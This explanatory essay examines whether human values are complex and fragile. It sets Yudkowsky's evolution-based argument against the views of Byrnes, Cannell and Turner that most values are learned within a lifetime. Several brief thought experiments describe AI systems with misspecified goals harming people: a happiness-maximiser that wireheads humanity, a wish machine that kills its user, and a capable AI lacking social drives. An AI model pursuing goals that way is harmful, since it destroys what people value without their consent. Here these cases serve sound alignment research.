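# Genome limits, lifetime learning and the argument that evolved human values are complex and fragile

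## The argument from evolution to complex and fragile human values

The argument that human values are complex and fragile concerns how much a powerful AI would have to get right for the future to go well. People value many things for their own sake, including friendship, knowledge and fairness. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, argued in blog essays between 2007 and 2009 that these values do not all come down to one simple principle. If they did, a programmer could perhaps write that principle into an AI and expect a good result. He also argued that an AI missing even one important value could produce a future almost without worth. He explained the variety of human values by arguing that natural selection built many separate drives into people. Around 2021 and 2022, other writers on the same forums disputed that explanation because they thought people learn most of their values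 within a lifetime.

### One criterion, many drives

Natural selection favours genes by a single criterion, inclusive genetic fitness, which is the success of an organism's genes in spreading through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Genes that raise this fitness become common over the generations. Humans evolved by this process, yet they do not want fitness above all else. They invented the condom, for example, and feel no instinctive horror at it.

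Yudkowsky tries to explain the mismatch in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). He grants that a creature with fitness as its only goal is possible in principle. It would eat because it knew that starved animals leave no descendants, and it would give up sweets as soon as they began to harm its chances of reproducing. It would need no separate hunger or curiosity, since knowing that food and information help reproduction would be reason enough to seek both. This leaves the question of why selection never built such a creature.

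His answer is mostly about the order in which abilities evolved. Long before any animal could make general plans, animals could learn by reinforcement: their brains registered some events as rewarding, and they came to repeat whatever had led to those events. Such an animal cannot work out that sugar eaten in autumn becomes fat, that the fat carries it through the winter, and that surviving the winter lets it mate in spring. But its genes can build a brain that finds eating sugar rewarding. A simple learner can connect the behaviour with this reward because the reward follows immediately, while the link to reproduction is distant and holds only on average. Selection added such rewards one at a time, for eating, nest-building, driving off competitors, helping siblings and sex, because each had gone along with reproduction among the animal's ancestors, but none of them rewards reproduction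 itself.

The ability to plan evolved later, in brains that already had rewards. Selection can only modify what already exists, whereas a human engineer might have thrown out the old rewards and given the planner the single goal of fitness, with a list of facts about what promotes it. Fitness is also a difficult concept. Biologists worked out inclusive fitness only in the twentieth century, and in Yudkowsky's view an agent that tried to maximise it without knowing about reciprocal altruism or costly signalling would have failed badly. Having the planner pursue the existing rewards was a much smaller change, so early humans planned how to get food and sex without any idea of fitness. Yudkowsky therefore describes one goal broken into "a thousand shards of desire", though the number is rhetorical.

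The biology behind this argument came from evolutionary psychology. Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) takes its title and main idea from a 1992 chapter by John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of that field. In a passage quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, they explain that selection cannot tailor an individual's behaviour to a particular situation. It can only leave behind mechanisms that worked on average in the past. Yudkowsky's example is the taste bud, a molecular sensor connected to reinforcement circuitry, which makes people want more food like the food they just ate. This helped people when sugar and fat were scarce. Ice cream contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything in the ancestral environment, but the mechanism still works the same way and now harms them.

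The case is strong for sugar. But the list in *Thou Art Godshatter* also includes singing and dancing, learning for the love of it, a taste for elegance and the music of Bach, and Yudkowsky treats all of these as the same kind of thing. In his account, the genes supply a reward for fatty food, and the animal then has to learn which prey tastes best. He does not ask whether a love of Bach comes from the genes or from learning, and the later dispute is largely about that question.

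### Rewards, drives and learned values

A few terms from the study of learning distinguish the two stages. A reward is a signal that strengthens or weakens whatever thoughts and actions came just before it. In an artificial system, it is a number, and the programmer decides what triggers it. In an animal, the brain's reward circuitry produces it.

An innate drive is a source of reward or aversion that develops under genetic guidance, without any learning. Hunger and pain are the standard examples. Steven Byrnes's *Two Subsystems* (revised 2026), part of a series on brain-like AI, equates innate drives with the components of the brain's reward function and distinguishes them from explicit goals such as getting out of debt. His *Valence & Normativity* describes the "drive to avoid pain" as a circuit that detects certain signals from the body and responds with a negative signal. The circuit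 does not contain the idea of pain, which a person has to acquire, just as they acquire the idea of debt.

A learned value is something a person comes to care about through experience. Byrnes calls these desires or goals, and in the same essay he describes how they could form. Suppose that opening a social media site is often followed by seeing somebody's approval. The brain's learning algorithm starts to assign some of the appeal of the approval to opening the site, until even the thought of opening it is attractive. The same transfer can happen within a train of thought, without any external event. Over years, repeated transfers can make a person care about things far removed from the original source of appeal, such as a political cause or a profession.

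On this picture, all caring traces back to innate drives, of which Byrnes thinks there are "probably hundreds". So someone can hold that evolution is the ultimate source of everything people value and still deny that it specified the particular things they value. The argument about complex values depends on a claim about the content of those values, not just their source.

Concepts like debt belong to a person's world model, the learned store of concepts and predictions that a brain or an AI uses to represent its surroundings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads and try out actions on it before taking them. It also cites Edward Tolman's 1948 work on rats, which could take shortcuts they had never walked after learning a maze. *A Definition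 and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) acknowledges that researchers still disagree about what counts as a world model, then offers its own definition. It matters for human values that the world model is learned, because a newborn therefore has no concept of debt, justice or Bach.

### Why many drives would mean a long description

"Complex" has a technical meaning in this argument. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it:

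$$K(x) = \min\{\text{length}(p) : \text{program } p \text{ prints } x \text{ and then halts}\}$$

A one-line program can print the string of 10,000 binary digits that repeats 01 5,000 times. For a string that records 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than one that contains the whole string. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) explain in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that there are far fewer short programs than strings of this length, so fewer than one string in $2^k$ can be shortened by more than $k$ bits. Fewer than one in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits.

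The digits of π look patternless, but a short program can print them indefinitely. Switching programming languages changes $K$ by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. No general method exists for calculating $K$. Finding a short program proves that an object is simple, but failing to find one proves little.

Complexity of value is the thesis that human values have no short description or, in the terms of LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value*, that they have high Kolmogorov complexity. Nobody has fully specified what people value, so this complexity can't be measured directly, and the case for the thesis has to be indirect. Part of that case does not depend on biology. The philosopher William Frankena listed things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation,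 and these are hard to reduce to one another. Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value* (2016) tests whether freedom can be reduced to happiness. A little more freedom often makes a person happier, so a weak agent that wanted only human happiness might promote freedom. A powerful agent with the same goal would do better to fill the world with brains set to maximum happiness, and it would no longer promote freedom.

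The other part of the argument comes from evolution. According to the wiki's entry, selection turned separate pressures into separate drives, so nobody should expect the resulting values to reduce to any one thing. A later version of the same page on LessWrong keeps this reasoning but introduces it with "One hypothesis is".

Yudkowsky's 2016 article shows most clearly how much the evolutionary account contributes to the argument. He argues that we should expect proposals to derive all value from some elegant principle to fail, because most strings of 1,000 bytes do not compress, and fewer than one in 1,024 can shrink to 990 bytes. (The true fraction is far smaller. Ten bytes are 80 bits, and the counting argument gives less than one in $10^{23}$.) But this holds for strings picked at random, and human values might be more like the digits of π, which a short formula can generate. The evolutionary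 account gives a reason to think otherwise, because a collection of drives, each left over from a different ancestral problem, resembles a record of coin tosses more than the output of a formula.

Strictly speaking, even human values might have a short program. Yudkowsky mentions a tiny one that would rerun whole evolutionary histories, discarding billions of intelligent species until something like humanity appeared. He dismisses it because it would take far too much computation and be morally monstrous. The working thesis is therefore that human values have no short description that anyone could actually use, and the formal definition is best read as a guide to what "short" means.

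### What one missing value could cost

Fragility of value is the further thesis that a future shaped by values missing one part of ours could lose nearly all its worth. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) claims that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals shaping it inherit human morals reliably and in detail.

His main example is boredom, which he treats as a value, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. Any agent with incomplete knowledge has to divide its effort between exploring new options and exploiting the best one found so far. For most goals, the efficient policy is to explore for a while and then stop, but people keep wanting novelty after exploring is no longer useful. A mind that had every human value except boredom, and the power to shape everything within its reach, would search for the best possible experience, find it, and replay it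 until the end of time. Each replay would be superb by the mind's remaining values, but most people would consider the outcome a waste of a universe.

Two more cases in the essay work the same way. One mind values the feelings people enjoy but does not care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels that it has made discoveries and helped friends while doing neither. Another makes real discoveries but does not value conscious experience, and nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits he does not know whether the last case is possible.

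Yudkowsky says that losing any one of several human qualities would ruin the future, but that losing others would not. *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), from the same month, puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a short list of such qualities, and adds that if an alien species had evolved just these few, "we might even want to be friends". This is in slight tension with the demand that the future inherit human values in detail. If a few qualities protect most of the value, much of the remaining detail may matter less.

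The argument rests on thought experiments that are persuasive because the agents in them are so powerful. A person who never got bored would be odd but harmless. Everything of value is lost only when an agent that lacks some human value pursues its other values to the limit and nobody can correct it. Yudkowsky does not offer the essay as a proof, and says that a full defence would draw on three quarters of what he had written for the blog Overcoming Bias.

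### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky spread the reasoning over several essays. In order, it runs:

1. Natural selection, working only on reproductive success, built many separate drives into people.
2. Those drives make up most of the content of human values.
3. So human values have no short description.
4. A future shaped by values that leave out a part of ours could lose nearly all its worth.
5. So a powerful AI whose goals lack that detail will make a poor future.

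The critics of 2021 and 2022 attacked the second step, the evolved-values premise. The first step can be true even if that premise is false. People feel hunger, pain and sexual desire whatever else they learn to want, though the number of such drives is debatable.

If the premise is rejected, step 3 loses its evolutionary support but keeps some other support. Frankena's list is still just as long, and the freedom example works equally well if people learn to love freedom at school. But the argument loses its particular reason for comparing values to a heap of historical accidents, and a defender of complexity would need to show that a lifetime's learning produces something equally hard to compress.

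Step 4 depends less on evolution than any other part of the argument. The thought experiment about boredom works the same way wherever boredom comes from. Yudkowsky does use evolution for a related point, that the human kind of boredom is a quirk of our ancestry which other minds have no reason to share, but they could just as easily lack a quirk that came from upbringing. His earlier *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) makes a similar case without appealing to evolution. It imagines a machine that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. The machine has an emergency regret button, and whatever its user wishes for, it steers away from futures in which he presses that button. A burning beam then crushes the user before he can reach the button, an outcome that scores very well by the machine's specification.

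Step 4 does not follow from step 3 either, although the two usually appear together. Fragility needs its own evidence, whether or not human values are complex. The wiki illustrates fragility with a telephone number, where getting nine of the ten digits right does not connect the caller to someone 90 per cent similar to a friend. But a telephone number is very simple. A photograph of a gravel beach takes millions of bits to specify, and nobody would notice if a few hundred of them changed.

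The last step relies on assumptions about machines. One is that intelligence does not bring good values with it, so a very capable agent could have no goal except making paperclips. Another, which is easy to miss, is that the AI cannot go back to humans for guidance once it is built. Yudkowsky's 2016 article defines complexity of value for such an AI, whose specification must contain every detail from the start. An AI that kept learning from people would not need every detail at the start, and perhaps people don't either, if they too acquire most of the detail after birth.

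## The view that a small innate system trains a learning brain

Steven Byrnes has a detailed account of how people might acquire most of their values after birth. He trained as a physicist and now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, a research foundation in California. In essays published in 2022 and revised in January 2026, he divides the brain into two parts. He thinks the larger part, which he calls the Learning Subsystem, makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain, starts out useless and has to learn everything it later does for the animal. The smaller part, which he calls the Steering Subsystem, works from birth. It runs reflexes and instincts, and produces the rewards and other signals that train the Learning Subsystem.

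### Learning from scratch

In Byrnes's sense, a part of the brain learns from scratch if its first outputs are random and don't help the animal survive or reproduce, and become useful only through a learning algorithm that runs during the animal's lifetime. In a talk to the AI research group EleutherAI, Byrnes gave two examples from computing. A neural network that sorts photographs starts with random weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its answers, so it labels photographs at random until training changes the weights. A new flash drive holds nothing useful until someone saves a file to it. Animal memory is similar, because a new memory is useful only later.

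Byrnes argues at length that learning from scratch leaves room for a lot of innate structure, which distinguishes it from the old doctrine of the blank slate. A programmer who wants a learning algorithm has to choose a rule for updating the weights, a layout for the network and many other settings. In the brain, all of these would be innate. For example, the convolutional network, a common design for recognising images, looks for patterns among neighbouring pixels and treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears. This layout builds in strong assumptions about images, but with random weights the network still can't tell a cat from a bus. Byrnes would count even 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 patches of cortex as learning from scratch, although he thinks the whole cortex runs roughly the same one.

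He thinks the Steering Subsystem is full of instincts, so he does not side with nurture against nature. He also points out that a trait can be innate in the ordinary sense even though the animal learns it. For example, a bird's brainstem might be able to recognize a good song but contain no instructions for singing it. The bird would try out sounds, its brainstem would reward the better ones, and after enough practice it would sing like the rest of its species. Most people would call that song innate, even though the circuits that produce it learned from scratch without an outside teacher.

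The same reasoning weakens the common inference that whatever all people share must be in the genes. People in different cultures have similar intuitions about how objects move, and students in introductory physics courses tend to make the same mistakes. Byrnes thinks a similar learning algorithm and a childhood spent picking up similar objects are enough to explain this, though an evolutionary psychologist might conclude that the genome builds a module for intuitive physics. A widespread love of friendship or fairness could in principle arise in the same way, from shared drives and the common features of childhood.

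Byrnes's third warning concerns plasticity, which means lasting changes in the brain, such as a connection between two neurons growing stronger. All learning requires plasticity, but so does keeping a simple count. Rats that have won more fights behave more aggressively, and researchers have found cells in the hypothalamus whose plasticity seems to record the wins. Byrnes compares this to the variable that tracks a player's health in a video game, which the game updates and uses without learning anything. Plasticity in the hypothalamus is therefore consistent with his claim that this region does not learn from scratch.

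The definition is imprecise about when learning begins. Byrnes often describes the learning parts as useless at birth, but concedes that this is too simple because learning can start in the womb. A fetus hears sounds and feels its own movements, and waves of spontaneous activity in the retina may give its visual system input to learn from. One reader with a background in neuroscience asked him when the brain's starting point is supposed to be, since growth and refinement happen together from the earliest stages. Byrnes answered with a test. If someone eventually writes a program that does the same useful computations as the cortex, for the same reasons, the test is whether that program looks like an algorithm that learns from scratch. This makes the hypothesis clearer, although nobody can run the test yet.

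### The anatomy

In Byrnes's account, the Learning Subsystem has three main parts: the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. The cortex is the brain's folded outer sheet, but he also includes the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and part of the amygdala. The striatum lies beneath the cortex and helps to select actions. The cortex and striatum together make up about 80 per cent of the human brain's volume, and the cerebellum, at the back of the head, adds about 10 per cent. The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, and the hypothalamus, a small region above it that regulates hunger, body temperature and hormones.

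Byrnes's earlier estimate of the learning share, which he used in the EleutherAI talk, was 96 per cent. He lowered it in July 2024 after deciding that the thalamus and the pallidum did not belong wholly on the learning side. He also expects to find minor exceptions elsewhere. Neuroscientists have not settled whether the broad division is right. Byrnes reports that a few agree with him, a few disagree and a great many have never considered the question.

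The telencephalon, a region that mostly coincides with the cortex and striatum, makes up 87 per cent of the brain in humans, 79 per cent in chimpanzees and 77 per cent in certain parrots, but 51 per cent in chickens, 45 per cent in crocodiles and 22 per cent in frogs. Byrnes concludes that flexible, intelligent behaviour needs a very large learning system. That is a reasonable conclusion about ability, but he gives the small innate system the decisive role in determining what an animal wants.

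### What the Steering Subsystem does

Programmers use the term "business logic" for code that meets a specific practical requirement, such as the rules in a tax program about who may claim which deduction. Byrnes thinks the Steering Subsystem contains a lot of the biological equivalent. For example, a circuit in the human brainstem causes vomiting by contracting particular muscles in a particular order. Other circuits keep a person breathing during sleep. These circuits can work without the learning part of the brain, and many of them have to work the first time.

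Byrnes uses this view to explain how newborn animals can be so capable. A foal can walk within an hour of birth. Byrnes prefers to think that separate reflex circuits get it onto its feet while its learning circuits are still useless, whereas some neuroscientists take this early walking as a sign that evolution has already trained the learning circuits. He compares the foal to a robot that has a learning algorithm and independent firmware, which takes over when the battery runs low and drives the robot to its charger. The robot can do this without any knowledge of charging stored in its learning algorithm.

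The Steering Subsystem gets its name from its job of training the learner. Squirrels and humans have broadly similar kinds of cortex, yet squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to manage their reputations. In Byrnes's simplified explanation, the squirrel's brainstem sends a reward when the animal buries nuts, while the human brainstem sends one when a person gains status. He compares this to AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games by playing against itself. It becomes very good at winning chess when rewarded for winning, and would become just as good at losing if rewarded for that instead. The few lines of code that check for checkmate never learn anything, but they determine what the rest of the program learns to do. Byrnes counts them as AlphaZero's Steering Subsystem.

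### Why a mouse needs two visual systems

A dark shape expanding in the upper part of a mouse's field of view is often a bird diving at the mouse. A mouse that had to learn this from experience would usually die in the first attack, so selection favours mice that run the first time they see such a shape. They need a detector for the expanding shape, a circuit that makes them run, and a connection from the detector to the circuit, all of which must develop without learning.

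If the visual cortex learns from scratch, it is an unsuitable place for the detector, though it might seem the natural one. Such a cortex gradually builds up a catalogue of patterns in its visual input, and then of patterns among those patterns. One of these may come to correspond to an expanding dark shape overhead, but the neurons that represent it acquire that role only through learning. When the mouse's brain is first developing, nothing distinguishes those neurons from their neighbours, so genes cannot guide a connection from them to the running circuit.

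The mouse avoids this problem because its brainstem has its own visual area, the superior colliculus. This area does not learn from scratch, so genes can specify which of its cells will detect the expanding shape, and therefore where those cells connect. As a result, the mouse runs from the bird even if its cortex has never learned to recognise one.

Other senses have the same duplication. Taste signals go to an area of the cortex and also to the medulla, in the brainstem. In fruit flies, smell signals go to the mushroom body, which learns, and to the lateral horn, which Byrnes assigns to the fly's Steering Subsystem. The neuroscientist David Linden has cited this duplication as an example of evolution's clumsy design. Byrnes disagrees, and says he would deliberately put two such systems into an AI modelled on the brain. His argument explains why an animal with a cortex that learns from scratch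 would need a second visual system. It is less convincing as evidence that the cortex does learn from scratch, because an animal might keep a fast, simple visual system for emergencies whatever its cortex was like.

The second set of senses also widens the range of possible rewards. The superior colliculus appears to detect faces, at least crudely, so a baby's Steering Subsystem can direct attention to faces before the baby has a concept of a face. But Byrnes doubts that any simple check on sights and sounds could trigger envy at the right times.

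### From drives to desires

Byrnes's distinction between innate drives and learned desires is easy to miss when one word covers both. When he writes about an innate drive behind altruism, he means some circuit that makes most people sometimes find helping others attractive, not the dictionary concept of altruism. He does not expect the innate circuits to correspond one to one with English words for motives.

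Byrnes's main example is the high-functioning sociopath, who can explain what honour or justice requires and answer questions about it correctly without feeling any pull to act on it. He infers that people can come to understand ethics through learning, but that the motive to act on it depends on innate social drives, which sociopaths have in an unusual form. He bases this partly on people he has known, and sociopaths may be unusual in other ways too. The example does at least show that someone can understand a moral concept without caring about it.

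Culture influences what people want through the same drives. If the most popular child in a school wears pink sunglasses, the other children start to want a pair, but if a child they despise wears them, they don't. Their reaction depends on how they already feel about the wearer, and Byrnes traces those feelings to innate social drives. So although he says that people learn their desires, he does not mean that they absorb whatever is around them.

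Byrnes also guesses that pseudocode (an outline of a computer program in plain notation) for the innate drives would run to thousands of lines, while pseudocode for an adult's learned desires would take millions or billions. He is unsure of the lower figure, and he calls his estimate of a few thousand lines for the human hypothalamus alone a low-confidence feeling. Nobody has written even a small part of either program, so the numbers are best taken as an indication of scale. If people have hundreds of innate drives, as he believes, a few thousand lines would allow roughly ten for each. Ten lines might describe a simple detector and a response to it, but could hardly describe what a judge means by fairness.

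On this view the evolved-values premise is false, because most of the content of human values is in the much longer program that each person learns over a lifetime. Human values are still complex, because the learned part is enormous and even the innate part is a few thousand lines of miscellaneous code with no elegant principle behind it.

Some people who work on AI find the smaller number encouraging, because copying a few thousand lines sounds much easier than specifying everything an adult cares about. Byrnes answers that a short solution is little use to people who don't know what it is. He also thinks most human drives are unnecessary for intelligence. An AI would probably need something like curiosity to learn at all, but sociopaths show that a mind can be highly capable without the usual social drives. A developer who left those drives out might notice nothing wrong until the system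 was powerful enough to do harm.

The account is weakest in explaining social instincts, the part that matters most for morality. A person can feel ashamed of a mistake in front of an admired colleague, although "admired colleague" is a learned concept and shame, on Byrnes's view, depends on an innate reaction. He has proposed that learned predictors connect the two, but in the EleutherAI talk he said that he could not yet explain the social instincts to his own satisfaction. If no such explanation exists, he said, the genome might build machinery specifically for analysing people, with blank slots for the individuals someone meets and a fixed procedure for working out who has high status. He believes that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares hold something like this view, and says that he can hardly blame them until his own explanation is complete.

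### Earlier versions of the idea

Jacob Cannell had already challenged the evolutionary picture on LessWrong in 2015, in the essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*. He observed that Yudkowsky's essays on the site drew on Cosmides and Tooby, who describe the mind as a large collection of specialised programs, each evolved to solve a different ancestral problem. Cannell called this the evolved modularity hypothesis and proposed instead a "universal learning hypothesis", in which all significant mental algorithms are learned. The innate part would be the machinery for learning and reward, a rough initial architecture and a small library of simple circuits, which he likened to a computer's operating system.

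Cannell bases part of his case on how brains grow. In an animal with a thousand neurons or fewer, the genome can specify every connection. A larger brain needs vastly more circuitry from about the same amount of genetic information, so in Cannell's account genes specify whole modules and build each one by repeating a simple pattern. The human primary visual cortex has some 200 million neurons, but he sees no reason to think it needs longer genetic instructions than a much smaller module. Cannell traces the idea to Vernon Mountcastle, who noticed that the cortex looks much the same from place to place, and finds further support in the success of deep learning, where simple algorithms acquire complex skills from data. The growth argument makes it plausible that genes leave most of the wiring to learning, but it does not establish how many drives they specify.

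Cannell and Byrnes have argued about that question at length. Cannell thinks that two general drives, curiosity and empowerment, explain most human motivation. Empowerment means preferring situations that leave many options open. In his view, a child who wants to control what happens soon learns that other people's opinions matter a great deal, and so comes to care about status without an innate drive for it. Byrnes objects that a newborn cannot tell which skills will give it more options later. Newborn bats flap their arms constantly and newborn humans do not, although flapping is useless to both at that age, so he thinks each species has innate drives to practise particular movements. Cannell attributes the difference to the shape of the arms. If Cannell is right, the innate contribution to human values could be very simple, whereas Byrnes's view includes a long list of innate drives.

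Byrnes does not claim that his division of the brain is original. He names Jeff Hawkins, an engineer and writer on neuroscience, the AI researcher Dileep George and Elon Musk among those who divide it similarly, and he says that Hawkins's writing helped lead him to the idea. They usually call the two parts the "old brain" and the "new brain". These terms come from the triune brain theory, popularised by Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan in the 1960s and 1970s, which holds that the brain has a reptilian core with two later layers on top. Biologists have since rejected the theory because the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all three layers. Byrnes therefore holds that both of his subsystems are extremely old and have grown more elaborate over time.

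Byrnes also disagrees with Hawkins about motives. Hawkins tends to attribute noble aims, such as understanding the universe, to the new brain, and hunger and lust to the old one. Byrnes holds that every motive, including the wish to understand the universe, begins in the Steering Subsystem.

### Beyond the forums

Neuroscientists began to hear about the model soon after Byrnes published it, when Brain Inspired, a podcast on neuroscience and AI, interviewed him about the series in October 2022 (*BI 151 Steve Byrnes*). His most prominent advocate since then has been Adam Marblestone, who worked on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team and now runs Convergent Research, an organisation that sets up scientific projects.

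Marblestone presented the model to general readers in an essay for the magazine Asterisk. He separates three ingredients of a learning system: its architecture, its learning rule and the signals that train it. He argues that AI researchers have largely mastered the first two but have paid too little attention to the third, which they may still learn something about by studying the brain. He had reached part of this view independently in 2016, six years before Byrnes's series, when he proposed that evolution had equipped the brain with many specialised training signals for different parts of the cortex.

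Marblestone's essay also cites biological evidence. In 2023 Fei Chen and colleagues catalogued the cell types of the mouse brain and found a disproportionate number of them in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. The essay takes this as a sign that much of evolution's innovation went into the steering regions, while the learning regions repeat a more generic design. Byrnes's model would lead one to expect this finding. But the same regions also regulate breathing, temperature and hormones, and they might need many cell types for those jobs even if the cortex held a lot of innate knowledge. More specific support comes from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, which found what looks very much like an innate social drive in mice. The laboratory identified circuits in the hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact when the animals meet again.

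Birdsong is more complicated than in Byrnes's invented example. According to Asterisk, a young songbird memorises an older bird's song and then practises thousands of times, while dopamine neurons signal whether each note has come closer to the remembered version. The bird seems to inherit a drive to copy its elders, and it learns both the song and the standard it judges its own singing by. This resembles the human case more than an innate template would, since people also learn many of their standards from those around them.

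Marblestone was more emphatic in December 2025, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast episode *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. When Patel asked him how people learn so much from so little data, Marblestone said he had recently become "obsessed" with Byrnes's theories, and compared the brain's reward functions to a large body of Python code that sets a curriculum for each part of the learner. But he also said that the work was very speculative, and that it was hard to say what the next experiment should be or how a graduate student could turn it into a paper. In the Asterisk essay, he estimates that a proper test would require very large brain-mapping projects and probably take more than a few years.

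## The view that the genome cannot point at learned concepts

In Byrnes's account, a mouse needs a second visual system because genes cannot guide a connection to cortical neurons that acquire their role only through learning. In July 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher then at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that the same problem applies to many human values. A crude detector for dark shapes can help a mouse escape a bird, but people also fear death, resent cheats and love their families, and no simple pattern of light or sound identifies death or cheating. If genes cannot attach a reward or an alarm to these ideas, people must come to care about them in some other way. Turner developed the argument in discussions with Quintin Pope, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and in September the two proposed an explanation of how people come to care about such things,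 which they called shard theory.

### The argument about addresses

Turner starts with an engineering problem in which a team wants to build an AI that values trees for their own sake. During training, the AI will learn a world model that will probably include a concept of a tree. The team therefore plans to write a program that reads the world model, counts the trees in it and rewards the AI accordingly. But the team has to write this program before training starts, when nobody can say which parts of the network will represent trees or how. Turner calls the tree concept inaccessible to the team.

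Turner thinks the genome is in the same position. A person's world model is probably in the cortex, which probably starts with random connections. Each person therefore has to learn the concept of death, and the location of the neurons that represent it can't be predicted before birth. Even the broad region that handles language varies from person to person. As with the mouse's cortex, genes therefore cannot connect the neurons that represent death to a circuit that produces fear. Turner infers that no innate circuit makes people afraid whenever they think about death. The same reasoning applies to every value or bias that depends on detecting a learned concept, and he concludes that the genome cannot hard-code many of them. He calls this obstacle information inaccessibility.

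Turner's standard for hard-coding is strict, since the circuit would have to fire only when a person is thinking about death. He accepts that genes indirectly help to shape everybody's concept of death, just as a programmer who chooses a training algorithm and data helps to shape everything in the finished network. But the programmer still can't tell from the network's activity when it is representing a tree.

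The senses do not present this problem, because the cells that carry signals out of the retina are in a predictable place. Genes could build a circuit that takes input from those cells, responds to the rough appearance of a cute face and releases a reward. Turner does not object to this kind of detector. But because it responds to a pattern of light, it might be set off by a doll and would not respond when a father thinks of his daughter while she is away at school.

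Turner had previously assumed that genes could act on social values directly, for example by detecting and rewarding thoughts about helping a friend. He now thinks no innate circuit can detect whether a person is thinking about their family, about cheating on a partner, or about someone they believe to be of higher status, or whether they think somebody is scamming them. He also doubts that genes can build circuits that recognise a sunk cost or a decision involving probabilities, both of which trigger well-known biases. People often persist with a failing project because of what they have already spent on it (the sunk cost fallacy), and they choose differently when the same odds are described in different words (the framing effect).

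The list also includes the difference between reality and fiction and changes in how a person understands the world. Someone who learns that animals are made of cells still loves their dog. Turner thinks no innate program detects the change and transfers the love to the new description of the dog.

One commenter thought the biases did not belong on the list. If the framing effect results from shortcuts that any limited brain has to take, explaining it does not require a detector. Turner agrees that there is no detector, but he finds this explanation too loose, because limited computing power could explain almost any bias and does not predict the ones people have. The social items matter more for the evolved-values premise. For example, Yudkowsky's account includes a reward for helping siblings. Turner thinks genes could supply such a reward only through cues that an infant's senses can detect,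 such as a familiar smell.

Turner's argument does not depend on the cortex being completely unstructured. He says that learning from scratch is enough to make a concept inaccessible to the genome, and that a learned concept could be inaccessible even if the cortex had some built-in knowledge. Pope and Turner later wrote that the cortex is "basically (locally) randomly initialized", and Byrnes has stressed the word "locally". In a comment on *The heritability of human values*, evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller's 2022 critique of shard theory, Byrnes says that the cortex's large-scale wiring seems to be mostly or entirely innate, and that it predisposes each area to learn certain kinds of pattern. So genes might well determine roughly where some kinds of concept form, and Turner's argument is strongest for concepts that the large-scale wiring does not separate from their neighbours.

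Turner's argument is that the genome cannot specify where the brain will store a learned concept, and it would apply to a genome of any length. People sometimes confuse it with the argument that the genome is too small to describe an adult's values. The problem Turner describes is like that of an electrician who has to connect an alarm to the shelf that will hold a library's books about death, before the librarians have decided where anything goes. Longer instructions would not help, because no one has chosen the shelf yet. If the shelf were already fixed, a single line would be enough. Length would matter only if the instructions described how to search the finished library, since a reliable search might take many pages. Several of Turner's readers proposed searches of roughly this kind, and he mostly answers that they sound complicated and would probably fail in practice.

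### Why Turner thinks the concepts are out of reach

In an appendix, Turner says that at least one of three possibilities must be true. The genome may have overcome the obstacle by a method that AI developers could copy. It may have done so by a method they cannot copy. Or it may never have overcome the obstacle, in which case it cannot directly address most of the interesting events in human thought.

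Turner believes that the genome never overcame the obstacle. If he is right, he would count this as enormous news for AI safety, because most people still grow up caring about others. There would then be a way to produce that concern without first finding the concept of a person inside a trained brain, and developers might be able to use something similar. It would be equally good news if the genome did overcome the obstacle by a method developers could copy. Only a method that works in brains but fails in AI would not help them, and one commenter argued that the genome uses such a method. He thought genes could pick out a concept by a few rough examples, but that this would fail in a mind much more powerful than ours, whose concepts might be very unlike human ones.

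Evolution could try a vast number of designs and keep those that produced useful behaviour, whereas people may get few attempts at building a very powerful AI. But engineers can plan, which evolution could not do. Turner does not think evolution's many attempts settle the matter.

He gives more attention to the possibility that concepts form in predictable places. The visual system learns to detect edges in one known area, then combines edges into shapes and eventually shapes into people. If every brain followed the same sequence, the concept of a person might always form in about the same position relative to the edge detectors, and a circuit could look for it there.

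Turner replies with the case of people born blind. Their brains develop very different functional areas, so he infers that their concept of a person forms somewhere quite different relative to those areas. A circuit that checked the usual position would find the wrong thing. If that circuit made people care about one another, those born blind would care less, but they do not. Turner concludes that the circuit either contributes little to caring about people or does not exist, and he thinks it does not exist.

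Turner's argument is good against a single circuit that finds the concept of a person by its position relative to the visual areas, but weaker against other possibilities. He infers that the concept is in a very different place in a blind person's brain, but gives no direct evidence for this. He also does not rule out several overlapping circuits, some of which use hearing or touch. He grants that his reply covers only one design, and that evolution might have found some other way to detect thoughts about people.

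Turner has revised his estimates several times. He first put the chance that evolution had built a circuit for detecting thoughts about other people at less than 4 per cent. After talking to Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, he put the chance that the genome reaches several interesting mental events at about 8 per cent. He lowered this to 3 per cent on 29 August 2022, partly because of a 1950s dispute about animal behaviour. Konrad Lorenz had attributed a chick's pecking to innate forces. His critic Daniel Lehrman cited work by Zing-Yang Kuo, who had traced it to movements that develop before the chick hatches. Turner took this as a sign that even promising candidates for hard-coding may not be hard-coded. But pecking is a movement, and how it develops is weak evidence about whether genes can reach an abstract idea.

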